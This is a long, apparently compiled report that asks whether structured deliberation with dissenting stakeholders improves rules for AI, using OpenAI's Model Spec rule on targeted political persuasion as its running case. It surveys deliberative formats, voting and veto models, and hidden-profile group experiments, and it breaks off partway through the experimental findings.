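# Does structured deliberation with dissenting stakeholders improve the rules set for AI?

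## The question, the formats and the standards of success

An AI norm is a rule or stated principle for how an AI system should behave or how people may use it. Companies set such norms in documents about their own models, legislators in statutes, and standards bodies and expert groups in standards and codes. People disagree about many of these norms, and a common proposal is that they should work on them together through structured deliberation. This means discussion under set rules on who takes part, what information they get, how they speak and how they decide. Whether it improves the norms is largely an empirical question, and the evidence comes from political science, psychology and, more recently, AI companies' own trials.

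### One disputed rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows an AI assistant to write one-sided political persuasion for a general audience but not to target particular people or groups. The assistant may write a speech for a general audience on why Candidate X is the best choice, whoever Candidate X is. It must refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use the money worries of British 18-to-25-year-olds to stir anti-government feeling among them.

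In the hardest worked example, a 41-year-old father describes himself, names the candidate he leans towards and asks the assistant to change his view. The assistant may give him only neutral information and general arguments for the rival, even though he wants to hear the other side and it is hard to see a victim. If it tailored the case to him, anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they hoped to manipulate. Neither users nor outside developers can switch this rule off.

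OpenAI says it wants both to foster intellectual freedom in politics and to protect civic conversation as its models become more persuasive, and these aims can conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) had committed the company to letting people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and their rankings departed from the company's rules in several areas, including political content. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, participants gave substantial support to more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of large-scale individualised targeting.

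Other critics worry that OpenAI is too relaxed. Fortune (2025) asked experts about the company's decision to downgrade persuasion in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which made tools to counter AI-manipulated content, called this a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to address malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to test before a model is released.

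This dispute is partly about facts, such as how much more persuasive tailoring makes a message, and partly about values, chiefly how far a company may restrict political speech to protect other people's votes. Deliberation might help with either, though probably in different ways.

The argument is still open. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can now take a side when a user asks but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the "red-line principles" unchanged, including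 a commitment not to allow the models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation.

### Who writes AI norms now

At OpenAI, mostly employees set the rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the rules, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other functions approves the result. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional public consultations. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", which *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) defines as an explicit set of principles in natural language. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

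Governments write AI norms into law, and the best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical and management standards, and expert groups draft codes of practice, including the EU's code for providers of general-purpose AI models. What participants can hope to achieve depends on the route. A company can rewrite its own rules within a month, but they govern only that company's models. A statute takes years to pass and applies to every firm in its scope, and its opponents can fight it in court and through elections.

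Models also don't always follow the rules written for them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, tested whether models follow their makers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Deliberation could therefore produce an excellent rule on persuasion and change little in what the assistant writes.

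### Five formats

"Deliberation" covers several quite different procedures. Three of the five described here are mini-publics, in which lay people chosen by lot or to mirror a population deliberate on a public question.

A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, often of around a hundred people. Organisers typically invite a random set of households, then select members from the volunteers to match the population on age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. Members meet over several days or weekends, hear experts and advocates, discuss in small groups with facilitators, and vote on recommendations. A simple majority is usually enough, though some organisers require a larger one. Companies and campaign groups appear as witnesses but have no vote. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, has set out five templates for assemblies on AI. According to The Living Library's summary,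 these range from citizens' reviews of AI summits and scientific reports to an independent global assembly.

The consensus conference, a Danish format, is much smaller. The organisers pick a varied panel of perhaps 10 to 25 lay people from volunteers. The panel spends a couple of weekends preparing and deciding what to ask, then questions experts in public for a few days and writes one report that all its members can accept. Because the members aim for agreement, a single stubborn panellist has far more influence than in an assembly that votes.

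The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which measures how participants' private answers change after deliberation. Researchers survey a representative sample, often several hundred people, then give them balanced briefing material, moderated small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and survey them again. Participants do not have to reach agreement. Many of these polls include a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, which makes them unusually useful as evidence. Participants give considered opinions on proposals that somebody else drafted, but do not write any new text themselves.

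Expert elicitation collects the judgements of specialists and sometimes combines them. The organisers choose people for their knowledge, using publication records or nominations by peers. In one common version, the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. To reach a group result, organisers may average the answers, give more weight to experts with good records on test questions, or set a threshold such as three-quarters agreement. Some report only the spread of answers.

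In negotiation among organised interests, the participants are delegates from companies, trade associations, unions, civil-society groups and government departments. The convenor decides which interests are represented, and each organisation chooses who represents it. The delegates usually decide by some form of consensus, which in standards work tends to mean that no important interest keeps up a serious objection. This is less demanding than unanimity, but it still gives a determined organisation something close to a veto.

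### Three kinds of dissenter

A dissenting stakeholder is a person or organisation that is affected by a rule and opposes the version that would otherwise be adopted. The persuasion dispute involves at least three kinds, and pooling the evidence about them would be a mistake.

Almost any mini-public includes lay people with a minority view. In an update on its grants for democratic input to AI, OpenAI described trials by one team, Collective Dialogues, in which every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to restrict an assistant from answering certain questions. Because they were few, majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with. Lay dissenters like these represent only themselves and can change their minds without consequences. They may also fall silent for social reasons unrelated to the merits of their view.

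A dissenting expert, like Etzioni, disputes a judgement about how the world works. New evidence could in principle settle the dispute, and the other experts can at least check the reasoning. But concern for reputation makes it harder to back down, especially for someone who has taken a public position.

Other participants represent organisations with a stake in the rules. For the persuasion rule, these might include a campaign consultancy that wants to sell tailored messages, a party that fears its rival will use them, or a civil-liberties group. A delegate who is convinced by the discussion may still have to vote as the organisation instructed. The organisation can also withdraw from the talks, lobby a minister, sue, or refuse to comply, options that a private individual in a citizens' assembly doesn't have.

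So a shift in lay opinion after two days of discussion in a deliberative poll is weak evidence that a trade association would change its position, and deadlock among lobbyists is equally weak evidence that a panel of citizens would fail to agree. The categories sometimes overlap. The researcher who defended OpenAI's approach when speaking to Fortune asked for anonymity because his employer had not authorised him to speak, and an expert in that position is partly an organisation's delegate.

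### "Better" and "legitimate"

People who favour deliberation may mean that it produces better rules or that it makes the rules more legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate these claims in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. An instrumental justification is that outcomes are better when the people an AI affects help to set its rules. A non-instrumental justification is that imposing contested values on people without their say is wrong even when the outcomes are good.

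This report uses four properties to judge whether a rule is better. A rule is informed if it takes account of what people know and don't know about the risk. It is specific if it settles real cases. OpenAI offers a usable test of this, in which one reader takes a realistic prompt and writes an answer that a second reader should recognise as clearly following or breaking the rule. A rule is workable if a developer can train and check for it and users can't easily evade it (the 41-year-old father's case is included for this reason). It is attentive to affected people if the drafters considered everyone it affects, which for political persuasion includes both the user who requests a letter and the neighbour who receives it.

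These properties can conflict. A very specific rule may be easy to evade. Adding detail also doesn't always add guidance. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers too obvious to help much with difficult cases.

A rule can be legitimate in two senses. It can meet a stated standard of fairness, for instance that the people it affects had a real chance to be heard, that all sides saw the same evidence, and that nobody changed the decision rule halfway through. It can also have perceived legitimacy, meaning that people believe the decision was fair and deserves acceptance. Surveys can measure that belief, but they can't show that the standard is the right one. Steingrüber and Baum point out a regress here, because any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as equal votes, that some of the people it governs may reasonably reject. The most demanding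 form of perceived legitimacy is losers' consent, where those who wanted a different decision still accept it as fair.

How much legitimacy a norm needs depends partly on whether people can avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, nobody has coerced them. If that assistant has become the standard way to shop, its makers may well have coerced them. By this reasoning, a campaigner whom one chatbot turns away has little reason to complain while other chatbots exist. The argument is weaker for the voters the campaigner is trying to reach, because they never chose the tool.

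A rule can therefore be good but lack legitimacy, or the reverse. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content may be the better rule, since the survey participants judged single prompts and had no particular reason to think about manipulation across millions of conversations. But OpenAI asked the public and then overruled it. The company concedes that more deliberation and expert input should come before larger changes, and that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. An assembly, by contrast, might follow an impeccable procedure and enjoy wide trust, yet recommend something that can't be built.

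### Capture, watered-down consensus and stalemate

Capture is control of a process or its result by an interest that the rule was meant to govern. The sign of capture is a change between drafts that favours that interest on the disputed point and traces back to its seats, money or private access, with no argument or evidence on record that others found persuasive. A final text that industry likes is not enough, because industry may have had the better argument. A firm that writes the rules for its own models controls the result from the start, so the test for company documents is whether deliberation loosens that control. One could count how often the firm adopted a proposal that went against its interests.

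Watered-down consensus is an agreed text so weak or vague that it no longer decides the disputed question. Steingrüber and Baum worry that when people disagree deeply, democratic approaches in general may produce only a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to regulate anything. OpenAI's two-reader test can detect this problem. If both readers are given the request for a letter about the neighbour and cannot tell from the agreed text whether the assistant may write it, the text has failed. "The assistant should respect democratic values" would fail. The line between broad and targeted persuasion is also a compromise, but it passes because it settles what the assistant should do. Mowshowitz remarks that few would disagree with OpenAI's five values and that they frequently conflict, so a list of values with no rules beneath it would also count as watered down.

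Stalemate means that the process ends, or drags on, without a decision on the disputed question. The signs are a missed deadline, a clause that disappears from the final text, or repeated extensions while the old rule stays in force. Deferral is harder to classify. Participants in OpenAI's survey also favoured erotica for consenting adults, and the company put that off pending further research, LLMBase reports. A postponement with a date and a named task is ordinary caution, but one without them starts to look like stalemate. The risk of stalemate depends heavily on the decision rule, because an assembly that votes by majority will nearly always reach a decision, whereas delegates who need consensus may not.

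### The comparison the question needs

Deliberation improved a rule if the rule is better than it would have been without deliberation. Steingrüber and Baum note that this claim can be general (people are typically better off when they have a say) or particular (they were better off in this case), and that the particular claim is weaker but easier to support. A good case study can support the particular claim, while the general one needs many cases or experiments.

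"Otherwise" can also mean two things. It can mean the rule that the usual authors would have written without deliberation, or the rule that would have emerged if people who broadly agree had discussed the draft among themselves. Only the second comparison isolates what dissent contributes. A citizens' assembly could beat a company's drafting team simply because its members spent four weekends on the subject, and a like-minded group might have done as well with the same time. Most formats also combine discussion with expert briefing, so the briefing alone could explain an improvement. A fair control group would get the briefing without the discussion, and whoever scores the rules should not know which group wrote them.

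Real rule-making rarely has controls like these. OpenAI's survey recorded what about 1,000 people preferred without deliberating, but nobody knows what the same people would have preferred after a weekend of argument with a campaign consultant and a disinformation researcher. The company's ordinary drafting doesn't provide a baseline without deliberation either, because its staff argue over the text. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once they write the trade-offs down precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete, so outside dissenters have to improve on what staff deliberation already achieves.

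## Theoretical reasons why disagreement helps or blocks a group

An outsider who disagrees with a drafting team could help by knowing something the team doesn't, or by improving a draft that everyone inside thinks is finished. But if the team needs the outsider's vote, the outsider could also stop it from deciding anything. Economists, mathematicians and political theorists have modelled both possibilities. We can't learn from their models how often either happens, but the models specify fairly exactly the conditions under which each can happen. Several popular claims for deliberation depend on conditions that disputes over AI norms rarely meet.

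### Many judges and one right answer

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet made the oldest of these arguments in 1785. Suppose three judges face a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 judges and about 98% with 101, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

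The same arithmetic shows that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right 35.2% of the time, and one among 101 judges is right about 2% of the time. A large vote is therefore a bad way to settle a question on which most people share a misconception.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't secure it, because voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence and concepts. Suppose the members of a citizens' panel on AI and political persuasion all read one briefing on how much tailoring strengthens a message. The briefing has a 75% chance of being sound, and each member is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it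 is misleading. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 members would be right 98% of the time. Because they share the briefing, the majority is right almost exactly when the briefing is sound, or about 75% of the time, and another thousand members would add almost nothing. Under these conditions, a dissenting expert who gets a second study into the briefing would help more than several hundred extra participants.

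Adding people who know less can also make a group less accurate. Assuming independence again, if an expert who is right 80% of the time votes with two lay members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. The majority does better than the expert only if each lay member is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Discussion gives members more sources in common, which makes their errors more alike, but it also widens the evidence each of them has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that discussion usually improves individual judgement, but warns of opinion cascades and bad opinion leaders. Suppose that discussion makes the three 60% judges always vote alike. The group still becomes more accurate if their shared view is right more than 64.8% of the time. The threshold would be 98% for 101 independent judges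 and 75% for the 101 who share a briefing. In theory, a small panel therefore has less to lose from groupthink than a large assembly.

### Diversity against ability

In Condorcet's model, people outvote each other's errors. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model people who improve each other's solutions. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a toy example, in which a rule has four possible drafts, A to D, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Ann can improve A into B and C into D, but sees nothing wrong with B. Bob can improve B into C, but gets stuck at A and C. Neither reliably reaches D alone, but together they always do, because each can improve the drafts where the other gets stuck.

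Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that far ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. The next solver then continued from there. With steps of up to 12 points, teams of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.6, and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers used similar steps and so got stuck in similar places, and Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability". However, the solvers differed little in ability, which limited how much it could affect the results. In the one run they describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

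They then proved that, for suitable group sizes, a random team beats an equally large team of the best performers from a bigger pool. This holds if no solver always finds the best answer, at least one solver can improve on any given inferior answer, and one solver is the best on average.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore turned this into an argument for democracy in *Democratic Reason*. Including more people tends to bring in more ways of thinking, so, other things being equal, a larger group should be smarter than a smaller one. Estlund and Landemore (2018) explain in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* that a random sample is the second-best choice when not everyone can take part, which is nearly an argument for citizens' assemblies.

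In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem hardly goes beyond its own assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you throw the die 50 times, the resulting team of 50 almost certainly includes all six solvers, who by assumption always find the answer together. If you throw it 10,000 times and pick the best 50, they will all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails, and the extra copies don't help. So the theorem compares all the solvers, including the best one, with the best one alone, whereas real job applicants or panel members aren't identical copies of each other.

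Hong and Page partly anticipated this criticism. They describe the identical copies as an artefact of a simplified version of the proof, and say that in the general version the best solvers are similar but not identical. But Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random team. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that diversity made the random teams succeed. Romaniega proved a rival theorem without copies, in which the abler group beats the more diverse one.

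Whether diversity helps also depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's random circle, the value of one point does not predict the value of its neighbour, so there is no pattern for experts to use. On smoother landscapes, which *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* treats as more realistic, teams of the best performers can outperform diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

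A dissenter is useful to a stuck group if they can see the next improvement. A former campaign consultant, for instance, might be the first to spot that someone claiming to be a 41-year-old father could be an impostor. This is a good reason to choose dissenters for what they can add, but it doesn't show that a randomly chosen panel will do better than specialists.

Ann and Bob also agree on which draft is best. Estlund and Landemore accept that the model requires this agreement and that diversity of fundamental values would harm the group's problem solving. For example, if Bob ranked the four drafts in the opposite order, he would undo each of Ann's improvements.

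### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

People who want different things can still reach a stable decision by voting if their preferences have a certain structure. Suppose a panel, split equally into three camps, must choose between banning all AI-written political persuasion, allowing it only for general audiences, and allowing all of it. Cautious members prefer the ban, then the general-audience rule, then full freedom. Moderates prefer the general-audience rule, then full freedom, then the ban. Purists prefer full freedom, but would take the ban over the general-audience rule because they think nobody can enforce a line between general and targeted messages.

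Two-thirds of the panel prefer the ban to the general-audience rule, two-thirds prefer the general-audience rule to freedom, and two-thirds prefer freedom to the ban. Whatever the panel adopts, a majority would rather have something else, and the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of votes. If the panel first votes between the ban and the general-audience rule, the ban wins and then loses to freedom. If it first votes between the ban and freedom, freedom wins and then loses to the general-audience rule.

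Suppose discussion convinces the purists that the line is enforceable, so they move the ban to last place. Nobody has changed their first choice, but the general-audience rule now beats both alternatives. All three camps now see the options as points on one scale from strict to permissive, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such "single-peaked" preferences rule out cycles under majority voting. Unanimity would also prevent cycles, as the philosopher Christian List notes, but it isn't necessary.

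List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used data from deliberative polls to test whether discussion brings people's rankings of options closer to fitting a single scale. Participants' rankings did move closer after deliberation, with larger gains on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues report that the gain did not come merely from participants agreeing more on the substance. This is among the more encouraging results for AI norms because it allows disagreement to persist.

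Black's result has two limits. First, it holds only for disputes on a single scale, and many disputes involve several at once, such as how strict a rule is, which users it covers and who enforces it. Second, somebody has to name the scale. If the briefing material presents the choice as "strict or permissive", the purists' worry about enforcement may drop out of the discussion even if nobody has answered it.

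### How a veto dilutes a rule

Even when everyone accepts the same scale, the decision rule can determine the outcome. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the current AI rule is at 2. A trade association wants 3, a regulator wants 6 and a campaign group wants 9, and each prefers the option closest to its own ideal.

The association is one point away from the present rule, so it will accept anything between 2 and 4. The other two would accept anything from 2 to 10. If all three must agree, nothing above 4 can pass, although two of them want at least 6. Majority rule can reach 6, and once there it stays, because the regulator and the campaigners will vote down anything lower and the regulator and the association anything higher. (Majorities can also overshoot. If the campaign group controls the agenda and offers 9 or nothing, the regulator will take 9, which is closer to 6 than 2 is.)

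If the association wants 1 instead of 3, it will accept only a rule between 0 and 2, and the others will accept nothing below 2. Unanimity then permits no change, but majority rule still reaches 6.

| The association's ideal | Changes that unanimity permits | Where majority rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 4 | 6 |
| 1 | None | 6 |

Persuasion can shift these limits, but unevenly. If discussion moves the association's ideal from 3 to 4, the ceiling under unanimity rises from 4 to 6, so each one-point shift in the ideal allows a rule two points stricter. If discussion moves the ideal from 1 to 2, the ceiling doesn't change. Deliberation under a veto therefore helps most when the reluctant party already wants some change.

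The fallback, meaning the rule that applies if the talks fail, matters just as much. With no rule in place (strictness 0), the association would accept anything up to 6, so a weak existing rule can prevent a stronger one. If legislators will impose 8 when the talks fail, the campaign group loses nothing by refusing a deal and will veto anything below 8. A company that invites outsiders to deliberate on its own rules usually keeps the present rule as the fallback, which favours whoever is happiest with it.

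George Tsebelis (2002) generalised this reasoning in *Veto Players*, a comparative study of political institutions. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Adding veto players can shrink the range of possible changes or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it. The effect depends on the new player's position. In the example, a fourth party with a veto and an ideal of 5 would make no difference, because it accepts everything the association accepts. A fourth party with a veto and an ideal of 1 would block every change. The common advice to bring in "more voices" can therefore be harmless or paralysing, depending on whose voices they are and whether they have a veto.

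A rule of strictness 4 is weak, but it can still be specific. Rules can become vague when delegates who can't agree on a number agree instead on a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards", which the association reads as 3 and the campaigners read as 9. The model omits this possibility, along with the side deals and threats to walk out that occur in real negotiations under consensus rules.

### Voting against one's own evidence

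A unanimity rule can lead to bad decisions even when everybody wants the same thing. A panel might approve a dangerous exemption to a safety rule even under the seemingly cautious requirement that all 12 members agree. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed why, using a model of juries whose members vote without talking first.

Suppose a 12-member panel must be unanimous to approve an exemption. The exemption is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each member has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. A member whose evidence suggests danger can change the result only if the other 11 all approve. If those 11 voted on their evidence, there are 11 signs of safety against one of danger, and the odds that the exemption is safe are almost 4,800 to 1, so it makes sense for that member to approve too. If every member reasons this way, approvals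 no longer reflect members' evidence, and the panel may pass a dangerous exemption that most of its members privately doubted. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as a jury that must be unanimous gets larger, while majority rule leads to far fewer wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

Real people may not reason like this. One reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives is that many voters simply want to express what they sincerely think. More importantly, members who can talk to each other can describe their evidence, so they don't need to infer it from imagined votes.

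In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) gave group members private clues and had them vote under simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the voting rule significantly affected the outcome, broadly as theory predicts. When members could talk first, they mostly shared their clues honestly, the differences between the rules shrank, and the groups chose better.

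The decision rule still matters when people talk. Some of Goeree and Yariv's groups had members with partly conflicting interests, but pooling clues still helped them because there was a hidden fact to discover. The trade association in the strictness example isn't missing a clue, because it already understands the others and simply wants a weaker rule. Discussion can help people share information that a veto would otherwise keep them from sharing, but it is much less effective against a veto used to protect an interest.

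### Should affected people or experts decide?

Apart from which procedures produce good or stable decisions, there is the question of who has the right to make them. Steingrüber and Baum base the case for giving affected people a say on uncertainty about values. A company can't justify its rule on political persuasion to those who object by proving it morally correct, because reasonable people and serious moral theories disagree. This leaves a "justificatory gap" that a fair political process might fill. A more practical argument is that people often know their own interests better than experts do, and experts may have biases that disadvantage groups they don't belong to.

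Defenders of expert rule can answer that voters sometimes choose against their own interests, and that Condorcet's theorem works at least as well for a panel of experts. They also have alternatives to voting for handling moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which assigns a weight to each moral theory, scores each option under every theory, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. But somebody has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about political speech will probably disagree about the weights too.

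David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, argues against expert rule while accepting that some people may well know better. He argues that nobody can identify these people beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. The argument is strong for questions about values but weaker for factual questions, where one can check a forecaster's record.

This suggests dividing the work, and Steingrüber and Baum favour hybrid approaches that do this. They split rule-setting into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and combining them into a verdict. For example, affected people might list the reasons, and experts might then add any that were missed. Steingrüber and Baum also want safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

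In a well-known objection, Lynn Sanders (1997) argued in *Against Deliberation* that deliberation favours people who speak in a calm, reasoned, educated style, and that listeners discount others even when their arguments are good. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way without having to present it as a contribution to the common good. The usual reply is that organisers can make this room within deliberation by using trained facilitators, small groups and speaking time for personal accounts. Defenders add that lobbying and written consultations also favour the articulate, since they reward skill and money at least as much. The reply is reasonable, but each process would still have to overcome the problem Sanders describes, and equal speaking time wouldn't be enough if nobody listens.

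Chantal Mouffe's *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) argues, against deliberative theorists, that politics involves conflicts no argument can dissolve and that any consensus reflects the power of whoever defined it. Presenting the result as what reason requires therefore hides who lost. Many deliberative theorists have since conceded much of this. Estlund and Landemore report that influential ones now accept that good deliberation may end in clear disagreement followed by a vote. That answers Mouffe fairly well where participants vote and publish minority views. It is less convincing for a consensus conference, whose panel must produce one agreed report, or for a company that announces "what the public wants" after averaging the views of people who want opposite things.

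### When there may be no right answer

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct, and so do Feddersen and Pesendorfer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the standard of correctness can be one that people have constructed rather than an eternal moral truth, as long as they settled it before the group started deciding. Suppose a company has already committed to letting users write general advocacy while minimizing the manipulation of individual voters. A group can then be right or wrong about which of two drafts does this better. Hong and Page need a stronger assumption, that every member ranks all the possible solutions in the same order. In disputes over AI norms, that ranking is often what people disagree about.

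Single-peakedness and the veto model start from what people want, so they make no such assumption, but they also can't show that the outcome is good. In the example, majority voting settles on a strictness of 6, and it would do so even if 9 would save an election from manipulation or 3 would protect legitimate speech.

The case for including dissenters with independent evidence is strong for the factual part of the persuasion dispute. On the part about values, participants can use deliberation to clear up factual misunderstandings, find a shared scale and reach a compromise, but no theorem shows that adding more participants or more diverse ones will bring the group closer to the truth.

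*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy from case to case. Such a system often depends on what Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do in a case but not on why. A libertarian and a paternalist might both want an assistant to refuse to tailor political arguments to the 41-year-old father. The libertarian objects because the request could come from an impostor, and the paternalist because tailored persuasion is dangerous even for those who ask for it. They can write that example into the rules now, but they will disagree once someone finds a reliable way to verify who is asking, because that removes only the libertarian's objection.

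## Controlled experiments on disagreement inside groups

A libertarian and a paternalist might both oppose tailored persuasion, each for a reason the other has not considered. A group benefits from such differences only if its members tell each other what they know. Since the 1980s, psychologists have been testing whether people do this. In a laboratory, researchers can control what each member knows and compare the group's choice with an answer worked out in advance. They can also give the same information to groups that agree and groups that disagree, to isolate the effect of dissent. The drawback is that most participants are students or paid volunteers, and their decisions are not carried out.

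### Groups that don't pool what they know

Much of this research uses a "hidden profile", a task in which no member can identify the best option from their own information, but the group could by combining what everyone knows. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simple pattern that would fit a small drafting team. Suppose three reviewers must choose between Draft A, which forbids tailored political messages, and Draft B, which allows them with a label. There are four reasons for A and three for B, all equally strong. All the reviewers know the three reasons for B and one of the reasons for A. Each also knows one reason for A that the others don't. A former campaign worker knows that campaigns would delete the label, a tester knows that the model often fails to add it, and a lawyer knows that it would have no legal force.

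Each reviewer therefore counts three reasons for B and two for A, and a vote without discussion would choose B unanimously. If they share all their information, A wins by four reasons to three. Extra reviewers with the same partial information wouldn't help, because Condorcet's theorem applies only to judges who are right more often than wrong.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, and all three had the same number of bad points. When every member read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member saw only two of A's good points but all of the bad ones. Together the members still had all eight good points, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

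Discussion even strengthened the initial mistake. In the groups whose information favoured candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had read those points at the start. The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by simple probability. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support their existing preference. Both effects work against the best option in a hidden profile, because the facts in its favour are scattered and nobody prefers it yet. Winquist and Larson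 (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of this scattered information the members discussed, not on how much they discussed what everyone already knew.

Researchers still use the task. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), for example, uses it to study groups with a language model as facilitator.

Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to help. In some groups they gave all four members information that favoured B, and in others they gave two members information that favoured B and two members information that favoured C. They reasoned that the split groups would have to argue and would discover A's merits in the process. Five of the 21 groups with one favourite chose A (24%), against two of the 17 split groups (12%). The gap could easily be chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit. All seven groups that chose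 A included at least two members who already preferred it.

This was a weak test of disagreement, however, because the experimenters controlled what people read but not what they concluded from it. Later researchers calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences.

### Dissenters who are wrong

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues published a better test about twenty years later, in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). They wanted to know whether disagreement itself helps, or whether it helps only because someone is more likely to start out right. In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, half of the groups whose three members all disagreed had found the best option. But there were only three options, so one member of each of those groups must have preferred the best one from the start.

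In the new experiment, students played a committee choosing among four candidates for an airline pilot job. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only some of these points: three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. In a trial run, 87% of students with the full information chose C, compared with 11% of those with partial information.

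The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed the sheets in. The experimenters used these preferences to form groups of three. This let them control disagreement directly, which Stasser and Titus had not managed to do. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the decision had to be unanimous. They discarded 14 groups because of faulty videotapes, which left 135.

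| What the three members preferred before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had the full information | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third another wrong one | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third the right one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third the right one | 59% |

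Dissent helped even when every dissenter was wrong. In the third and fourth rows, where everybody began with a wrong answer, 12 of the 46 groups found the right candidate, against 2 of the 28 groups whose members agreed. This is surprising because most models of group choice assume that a group will settle on something at least one member wanted at the start. The result is statistically fragile, since the p-value was 0.044 and one fewer success among the dissenting groups would have pushed it above the usual 5% threshold.

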